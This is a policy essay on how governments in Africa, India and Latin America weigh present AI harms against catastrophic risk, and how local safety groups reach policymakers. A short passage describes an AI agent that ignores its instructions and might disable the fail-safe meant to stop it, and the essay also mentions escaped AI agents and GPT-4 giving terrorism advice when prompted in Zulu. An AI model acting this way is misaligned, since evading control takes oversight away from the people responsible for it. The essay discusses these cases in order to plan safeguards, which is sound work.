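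Orembo's deeper point, beyond missing tests, is that many safety rules are written for countries with working courts, a strong data protection authority, reliable electricity and a free press. Suppose a lender publishes a report showing that its software wrongly rejects market traders. Without journalists to pick up the story and a regulator to order a correction, the lender has met its duty to publish but the traders still have no loans.

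She calls such harms "existential" because of their "slow violence". They can ruin many lives without producing a single event that a safety institute would investigate, though they are not existential in the usual sense of threatening humanity's survival.

Managing deployment risks does not remove model risks, since careful use by one hospital does not stop an attacker from using the same model to plan a blackout. Orembo also wants African institutions to test imported frontier systems. She argues for adding deployment risks to safety work, so her argument does not justify a government leaving model risks out.

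### Severe risk in small economies

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (February 2026), Ireri, Abungu and colleagues start from a similar observation, that most safety tests reflect conditions in rich countries and their results may not hold elsewhere. They conclude that those tests could miss catastrophes as well as everyday harms.

They define a severe AI risk as one from a frontier system that leads to "critical harm", and set two main thresholds:

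- the death or grave injury of thousands of people, usually over months (hundreds within weeks also count)
- economic loss or damage equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP

The second threshold is a response to the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which set the economic limit at hundreds of billions of dollars. By Ireri and colleagues' figures, a $200 billion disaster would cost about 6% of Britain's annual output, but about one and a half times Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

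A threshold set as a percentage of national GDP can also miss severe disasters, because a disaster could wipe out a poor province of a large country and still cost less than 5% of GDP. The threshold for deaths would catch some of these cases. Ireri and colleagues say the exact level is debatable and expect to adjust it.

Their model of how harm arises has three parts. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard. Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of 1955 to 1966, which used much the same eradication strategy everywhere. Malaria was the hazard in every region, but the campaign succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where more areas were exposed and public health systems were weaker.

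A risk also has to pass two tests. The first, amplification, is whether the harm would have stayed below the threshold without frontier AI. An attack that blacked out a capital city would pass if the group found the flaw in the grid only with a model's help, but not if it could already cause the blackout and used a chatbot only to write its ransom note. Investigators may find this hard to prove, since disasters usually have several causes.

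The second test is suddenness. A system that caused 1,000 deaths over a decade would not qualify, because Ireri and colleagues regard slow harm as a societal effect that needs other methods. This test excludes nearly all of Orembo's examples. Separating sudden from slow harm is reasonable for people designing emergency tests, but a ministry that used only this framework would overlook the harms Orembo describes. It could also miss new kinds of catastrophe, because the framework covers existing dangers that AI makes worse.

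### The same outbreak in two countries

Suppose two countries each face a 1% chance per year that someone uses a frontier model to make and release a pathogen there. One detects outbreaks within days and has enough hospital beds. The other has few laboratories, and its clinics often lose power.

| | Strong coping capacity | Weak coping capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack each year | 1% | 1% |
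| People infected before authorities contain it | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 5% |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.5 | 20 |

The hazard is the same in both countries, but the expected harm is 40 times greater in the second, where slow detection exposes more people and poor care makes each infection more dangerous. Only the second country would cross the threshold for critical harm.

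Although the numbers in this example are invented, the weaknesses it describes exist in sub-Saharan Africa. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the World Health Organization's benchmark of 4.45. Ireri and colleagues add that a weak state may also make an attack more likely, because attackers face fewer obstacles. If the chance of an attack in the example's second country were 2%, the expected deaths would double to 40.

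Better disease surveillance in the second country might limit infections to 10,000. An attack would then kill 500 people, and the expected toll would fall from 20 deaths a year to 5. Safeguards by the foreign developer that halved the chance of an attack would reduce the expected toll to 10, so local capacity achieves more in this example.

The example also gives those who put present harms first a good reply, because twenty expected deaths a year are few compared with the toll of malaria, and a health minister might save more lives with bed nets. But 2,000 people falling fatally ill within weeks could stop hospitals treating anyone else, which the yearly average doesn't reflect. Surveillance would also be useful for more than a rare attack, since Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year.

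### Proposals for African capacity

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, begin with harms that are already visible or close. They recommend:

- a human rights approach that protects the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with test sets in more than 25 African languages
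- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years

Their evidence of present harm varies in strength. Altered audio and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential vote. The example from Zimbabwe is weaker, since it reports only activists' fear that the authorities could misuse facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo.

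Segun and colleagues also cite a global index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data were collected between November 2021 and November 2023, before most of the strategies appeared, so the number may be higher now.

One passage has "loss of control" in its heading but discusses autonomous weapons, private military companies, and armed groups that might seize military AI or use public tools for propaganda. It does not describe an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. The proposed institute could still work on that danger, because it would test African models, study large-scale risks and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

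In the Brookings brief *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) give more weight to catastrophe. They warn that advanced AI could cause mass devastation or even human extinction before it delivers its promised benefits. They make proposals for the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa initiated and delegates endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025.

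The council would first convene a temporary group of experts to agree on a regional position and represent Africa at international meetings. It would then set up a permanent task force to research local risks and check that the models in use meet safety standards. Wiaterek and colleagues prefer a regional body because national governance plans often take 12 to 24 months or longer, while AI capabilities advance quickly.

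The council may be poorly suited to host a safety body. It is expected to concentrate on building an AI economy and to avoid heavy regulation, so the task force might have to criticise products that the council was promoting. Orembo would place a regional institute under the African Union instead. Under either arrangement, 54 countries could share a few specialists instead of each finding their own.

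B&FT's *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026) argued in December 2026 that African governments and businesses still needed to learn to evaluate AI independently.

### Indian and Latin American versions

India's IT minister made this argument briefly when he tied AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness. Researchers have developed it further through the Global South AI Safety Research Network, whose partners include a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Brazil's ITS Rio. At the network's launch, Dr. Aneja said that the countries with the most to gain from AI for development are also the most excluded from safety governance, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

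The network's first five projects cover tests in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems. Most of this work is about deployment risk. The project on evaluation methods could extend to dangerous abilities, but its title does not require this.

The argument's third step also has critics in India. They include the columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni, who wants Indian institutions to evaluate foreign frontier models, and Balaraman Ravindran, who called for independent inspection.

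In Latin America, the Globethics position paper accepts the ranking in the fifth step but still covers frontier models. Brazil is an exception to the third step because it wants to train advanced models itself.

### Testing the premises

Scarcity matters most for expensive measures. Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware to run the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, while equipment for a mid-sized model costs $4,500 to $9,000. They estimate that a project using 50 million tokens (units of text) from a commercial model costs up to $6,000 a month, though the tokens themselves would cost only $500 at their minimum price of $10 per million. Researchers can save more by using small models for routine tests and frontier models only for difficult cases.

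A government can afford these sums, though many university departments cannot. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. A shortage of either is a good reason to share an institute with neighbouring countries or borrow another country's tests, but it does little to justify doing no testing.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* discusses the view that AI safety is a "luxury good", something governments attend to after meeting basic needs. It objects that many AI harms have already arrived, and that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. The first objection is right about disinformation and surveillance, but it does little to support prioritising biological weapons risk, since a government could agree that present harms are urgent and still postpone everything else.

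The evidence for present harms is strong enough to justify acting on them, but present and catastrophic risks sometimes overlap. The Brookings brief reports that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. One team of Zulu speakers could test models for both that failure and bad medical advice.

Governments that argue foreign models are out of reach still propose rules on bias, because they can regulate the banks, clinics and ministries that use the models. They could use the same power to ask for the results of the models' safety tests. If local law could do nothing about a Californian model's ability to plan an attack, it would struggle with that model's bias too.

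Countries that build no frontier models may also have some influence over the companies that do. Abungu, Malonza and Adan raised that possibility in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), a month after the Bletchley summit. A later panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, suggested that these countries pool resources and use access to their markets as leverage.

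In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A small country might fear losing the programme if it demanded that the tools be tested in local languages, but a group of countries would have more bargaining power.

Missing out on AI would be harmful, as argued in the fourth step, but adopting it would not prevent every loss. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues warn that companies in rich countries may automate work they now send abroad, which would hurt countries that compete on low wages whether or not those countries adopt AI. Wider adoption also means that a failure can do more damage, because more clinics and power stations depend on the same model.

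Governments face a trade-off between safety and development, because a specialist who spends a month testing a model for biological risks cannot spend that month improving crop forecasts. A small safety programme would keep the trade-off small. Wiaterek and Perlo, in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, go too far in calling the choice a "false dichotomy", though they are right that an unreliable medical tool helps nobody.

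The premises therefore support spending more on capacity and present harms than on catastrophic risk, but not spending nothing on catastrophic risk. A government could spend nine-tenths of its AI safety budget on bias, privacy and exclusion, and still assign two people to obtain developers' test results and plan for an emergency.

### Which capacities serve both aims

Some forms of capacity-building help with present harms and catastrophic risk, while others help with only one.

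| Capacity | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computer incident response | Fraud and attacks on banks; little help with bias | Large cyberattacks, and escaped AI agents if staff know what to look for |
| Evaluation in local languages | Mistranslation, false information and bias | Useful only if the tests include dangerous abilities |
| Disease surveillance and laboratories | Ordinary outbreaks; no help with unfair AI decisions | Earlier detection of an engineered pathogen |
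| Public education about AI | Deepfakes and scams | Little help |
| Data centres | Wider access to AI | Safety tests, if somebody reserves computing time |

Incident response is the easiest place to start because India, several African countries and others already have computer emergency teams. These teams can isolate a hospital's network after an attack, but a trader with an unfair credit score needs a complaints office and a right of appeal.

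Evaluation has the most potential to help reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, but only if evaluators are told to test for both. A laboratory that measures fairness in Yoruba or Hindi already has people who speak the language, but it would need biologists or security specialists to judge whether a model's answers were dangerous.

Biosecurity is the capacity an AI ministry is most likely to overlook, because the laboratories and clinics belong to another department. Ireri and colleagues warn that a shortage of sensors could delay detection of a biological or chemical release until casualties mount, and that power cuts could disable an early warning system. Ordinary spending on health and electricity, even if not counted as AI safety, would reduce both dangers.

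Unreliable infrastructure also weakens human oversight, the safeguard that most of these governments prefer. A supervisor in Kampala cannot stop an AI agent if the internet connection fails. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend fail-safe designs that do not depend on constant supervision. An agent that manages a town's water system could hand control back to local staff whenever it loses contact with its supervisor. That would protect the town during a routine network failure and limit an agent that had begun to ignore its instructions, provided the agent could not disable the mechanism.

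## AI safety groups and their work with policymakers

Small organisations in Africa, India and Latin America are trying to advise ministries on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, though most put more effort into training and research than into work with governments. Some of them brief officials or work on draft laws, but there is little evidence that they have changed what a government wrote about catastrophic risk.

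### Groups in Africa

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, trains early-career African researchers. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote the paper on severe AI risk in small economies and the Brookings brief on the Africa AI Council. ILINA was still recruiting in early 2026. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website, gives a February deadline for a fellowship with a governance track and a technical track. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk.)

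The ILINA Program's policy work is mainly research that officials could use. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* asks for projects that turn test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into recommendations for governments. It also asks fellows to test how people could misuse models, including for biological and chemical harm.

AI Safety South Africa focuses on "global catastrophic risk from advanced AI", according to its founder, Leo Hyams. From January to April 2026 it ran a research fellowship in Cape Town on cooperation between AI systems and people. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship!* reports more than 1,000 applicants, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports 10 participants. The donation pages of AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Institute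 for Safe AI have the same description, so the organisation has probably changed its name.

Cape Town already has some of the skills a national testing body would need. Effective altruists at the University of Cape Town (UCT) organised South Africa's first workshop on AI safety in 2023, as Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* records. At a later meeting, announced in AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*, two members presented tests of what AI systems can do on their own, which their team was building for Britain's AI Safety Institute.

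UCT's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is more concerned with present harms. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* singles out women and girls harmed by fake content and disinformation. The hub's organisers plan red-teaming workshops, a course in technical AI safety and a diplomacy curriculum for African policymakers. The hub's direct work with governments includes quick research on request and support for African delegations at international meetings, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *Policy & Governance Work*.

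The hub's partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, also helped found a civil society network on trustworthy AI in the Global South, according to the center's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, a smaller group with six leaders, wants more Africans at an AI governance summit in Geneva in 2027 and has begun talking to organisers in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa about a network of hubs.

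### Groups in India and Latin America

The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has the most direct link to a national text. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted India's Guidelines, which include a subsection on loss of control. His role doesn't show that the centre supplied the wording, since the ministry picked the committee and its members came from government, industry and universities.

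In Latin America, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, or ORCG) has worked since February 2023 to connect officials in Spanish-speaking countries with experts. It covers pandemics and nuclear winter as well as AI. Most of its AI work in 2024 was about European law. According to its review of that year, ORCG took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and wrote a report on European supercomputers. It also published a short analysis of AI regulation in Latin America.

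The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, calls itself the largest in Latin America. It mostly prepares people for research careers through courses and a fellowship that the directors planned to expand from six scholars to 15. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* also describes a governance think tank that would advise Argentine politicians, but the directors had not yet raised the money for it. A sister project, the Latin American Network for AI Safety, aims to connect researchers and policymakers. BAISH says the network operates in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

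In Brazil, the Centro de Estudos em Governança de Inteligência Artificial (CEGIA) works on the country's AI bill. Its director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris, gave a talk on the bill at an online hackathon for the Global South, according to Apart Research's *HackTalk*. He also advises the Buenos Aires hub on planning its governance work. An unsigned hackathon page, *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, lists two more groups, AI Safety Brazil and AI Safety Mexico, which has a project monitoring Mexico's AI rules.

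The table gives the size and funding of the five groups that have published the most about them.

| Group | Size | Funders and sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Fellows, at $3,500 each in 2024 | Donors, through the American non-profit BERI |
| AI Safety South Africa | 10 fellows in early 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation, for the fellowship; donors, through the non-profit Ashgro |
| UCT hub | 15 honours students, four master's students, one doctoral student | Britain's foreign ministry; Canada's International Development Research Centre |
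| ORCG | Four areas of work, including AI | Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy, for AI projects |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | 16 volunteers; over 250 people in a chat group | grantmaking.ai ($27,000), BlueDot Impact ($15,000), Coefficient Giving ($12,500), Kairos ($6,000) |

The American funder Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The four grants to the Buenos Aires hub total $60,500.

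### How groups reach a government

Almost anyone can respond to a public consultation, but the deadlines are often short. ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, finished its comments on a new version of Brazil's AI bill two weeks after the Senate rapporteur presented it. In *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), the institute explains that because of the short deadline it covered only a few points, which it chose because they were simple or had a large impact. A group that wanted to add a provision on loss of control to a bill would need to define the risk, choose a test and name a regulator, which is hard to do in two weeks.

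Groups can comment on draft policies outside formal consultations. In August 2026, CIPESA, a digital rights organisation for East and Southern Africa, sent recommendations on Kenya's draft AI policy to the drafting committee, as Kambua (2026) explains in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. It asked for stronger human rights protections and closer alignment with regional and international AI frameworks. In September, a government official told Kimaiyo that public participation would begin only after two senior officials had approved the draft.

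Members of a drafting committee have more influence, because they can propose wording before there is a text to criticise. Ravindran sat on such a committee in India, and Orembo sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. This form of influence is also the hardest to trace, since adopted clauses aren't attributed to the people who suggested them.

Briefings reach officials who would not read a research paper. In September 2026, Emmanuel Kata of Kenya's ICT Security Directorate attended a presentation of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* at Daystar University. He was also the official who described the progress of the AI policy, so the report's warnings about misuse and unreliable safety tests reached someone close to the drafting. His own comments were about fast-growing threats and the ethical use of AI.

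Other briefings focus on different risks. Qhala Trust has taught classes on AI governance to policymakers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and its brief based on those classes is about inequality, biased algorithms, opaque decisions and intrusive use of data. Policymakers who attended only those classes might not learn that a model could help someone make a weapon.

A seconded expert works inside a ministry while another organisation pays their salary. The UCT hub's offer of research and technical assistance and ORCG's work with national delegations to the OECD are looser arrangements. Outside advisers can answer a ministry's questions, but a seconded expert might also notice issues that officials have not thought to ask about.

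Governments can also learn about frontier risks by nominating someone to the panel that comments on the *International AI Safety Report*. Wiaterek and colleagues note that representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya advised on the 2025 edition. Brazil's nominee that year was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a mathematics and computing researcher at the University of São Paulo, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025). A professor on the panel will know the evidence well but may have no part in writing the country's laws, so the nomination helps most if the government later asks the professor for advice.

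### From submission to text

#### Autonomous weapons in Brazil

On 24 April 2024, Senator Eduardo Gomes presented a preliminary new draft of Brazil's AI bill. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a network of digital rights groups, called the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons "surpreendentemente permissivas" (surprisingly permissive). It also objected to facial recognition in public security and to the draft's list of high-risk systems, which only partly restored the original bill's list.

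Gomes's version from shortly before the December vote addresses some of the coalition's concerns by banning autonomous weapons and most real-time biometric identification in public, but it exempts national defence.

The coalition probably helped keep the subject before the senators, but neither document shows that its submission caused the changes. It argued about violations of marginalised people's rights, not about catastrophe. Even so, autonomous weapons are the only form of large-scale misuse that the bill names, so a digital rights network worked more visibly on that clause than any group concerned with existential risk.

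Later proposals, such as Batista's suggested definitions and CGI.br's technical note, could not be compared with a final text because the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies. The foreign policy think tank CEBRI has proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil. Gomes instead gave the coordinating role to the existing data protection authority.

#### India's safety institute

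India's IT ministry held consultations about an AI safety institute on 7 October 2024. *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the participants as Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, three industry bodies, the Indian Institutes of Technology, the consultancy The Quantum Hub and two digital rights groups. None of those listed is a non-profit that specialises in catastrophic risk.

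The same article reports a decision to shift the institute's focus from regulation to setting standards, identifying risks and detecting damage. The November 2025 Guidelines are consistent with that decision, since they give the institute no power to demand access to a model. Companies had an obvious interest in this result, but the ministry may have preferred it anyway. The article does not record who argued for which position.

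#### Safety institutes in Kenya and South Africa

According to a September 2025 summary of Segun and colleagues' safety agenda, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues recommended a continental one. Kenya's 2026 draft policy proposes an independent national institute to test and red-team models, run benchmarks and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa. The draft would also create a National AI Council and require impact assessments and independent audits for high-risk systems.

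This would give Kenya a body able to look for dangerous abilities, which its 2025 strategy did not include. But the idea could have come from several places. Kenya already belonged to the international network of safety institutes, Britain was paying for the policy process, and Orembo, who favours African testing of imported systems, was on the committee. The draft could also change before the government adopts it.

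South Africa's draft also included a national AI safety institute, one of at least six new bodies listed in TimesLIVE's *Draft AI policy charts ethical path to digital growth* (2026). The campaign group Free SA told Parliament that several of the proposed bodies would duplicate existing ones and raise costs for small companies, but the four named in ChannelWise's *Free SA highlights the dangers of overregulating AI* do not include the safety institute. The government then withdrew the whole draft because of its invented references, so neither Free SA nor the institute's supporters can claim to have decided the outcome.

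Even if the draft had been adopted, it might not have led to tests for catastrophic risk. DLA Piper lists the draft's main challenges as biased algorithms, data governance, cybersecurity, job losses and misinformation, and a new institute would probably have started with those.

### Money, posts and language

Most of the publicly reported funding comes from Britain and North America. Foreign funding is common in African AI research, and the International Science Council (2026) reports that foreign governments and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya. Foreign donors also choose which projects to support. ORCG had secured money for its AI governance work, including projects on European AI law, when it warned that it might have to end everything else unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month. The projects at risk included its closest work with Latin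 American governments. ORCG planned workshops and simulation exercises to help officials from Colombia, Chile, Costa Rica and Spain prepare for severe new risks, including those from advanced AI.

Few of the groups can offer a career. The directors in Buenos Aires paid a part-time operations lead and some community managers out of their own donations, because the terms of their earlier grants ruled out salaries. They estimated that a full-time post cost $3,000 a month, or $18,000 to employ a governance lead for six months. In Nairobi, ILINA wanted to raise its stipend to $12,000 to match other fellowships on existential risk, but the ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* appeal was still $79,950 short of its target.

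Successful training can also take people away from local policy. The Buenos Aires hub has helped five of its members find full-time AI safety jobs, at organisations such as Apart Research and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The hub counts this as success because it wants to place people wherever they are useful. But an Argentine ministry that needs an adviser benefits only if some of them work on Argentine policy.

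Language is a further barrier. BAISH's 13-week course requires good English, although Argentina's officials write their policies in Spanish. The *International AI Safety Report* has a Spanish summary, but a legislator drafting a clause on general-purpose models would also need the technical papers behind it.

### Whether the groups bring an outside agenda

Critics say that work on catastrophic risk reflects the worries of rich countries. PROSIC (2025), a research programme at the University of Costa Rica, describes a "divorcio" (split) between global risks and the real risks in Latin America. It treats alignment, control and technical safety as global concerns, and inequality, disinformation and fragile institutions as Latin American ones. Chinasa Okolo told iAfrica that "Western-centric approaches" dominate AI safety and often leave out the lives of people in the Global South.

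Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made a similar case at a roundtable that AI Safety South Africa helped to run on 20 February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he accepted that some scientists should study AI that goes rogue, but said the real existential threats to Africa were those to democracy, social harmony and people's ability to make their own choices. Orembo uses the word "existential" similarly.

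The critics can find support in the groups' own documents. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invites research on how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. A researcher who accepts that task starts from the conclusion that governments worry too little. Public health campaigners also start from a conclusion, but they can show a minister last year's measles deaths. Safety groups have no such count for a catastrophe that has not happened, so they have to argue from tests and from weaknesses such as poor disease surveillance.

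In its newer list, ILINA asks for evidence from African countries and for research on how frontier AI could cause harms there that would not otherwise occur. At a webinar in 2025, speakers discussed work by Mino Health AI Labs, a Ghanaian company, on how someone could use an AI system trained on biological data to design toxic agents. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) treats this work as a challenge to the view that AI cannot yet create biological weapons. That goes too far, because designing a toxic agent is only one step towards making a weapon. Still, an African developer raised the danger because of its own work, without a foreign donor having to point it out.

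The source of funding doesn't settle the dispute over whose agenda is foreign either, because groups that put present harms first also depend on foreign money. Britain and Canada fund the UCT hub, whose director, Jonathan Shock, argued in UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* that global safety work has concentrated on existential risks and neglected African problems. In June 2026, African and European organisations launched a four-year project to bring African perspectives into international AI rules, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*.

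The two sides also want some of the same things from governments. Thigo said that scientists need access to models for safety research, and suggested that African governments use companies' interest in their markets to negotiate better terms. The roundtable panel favoured safety benchmarks and audits in public procurement, and Okolo called for African safety institutes. A group worried about biological weapons could support all of these proposals and also ask that procurement contracts require a test for that risk.
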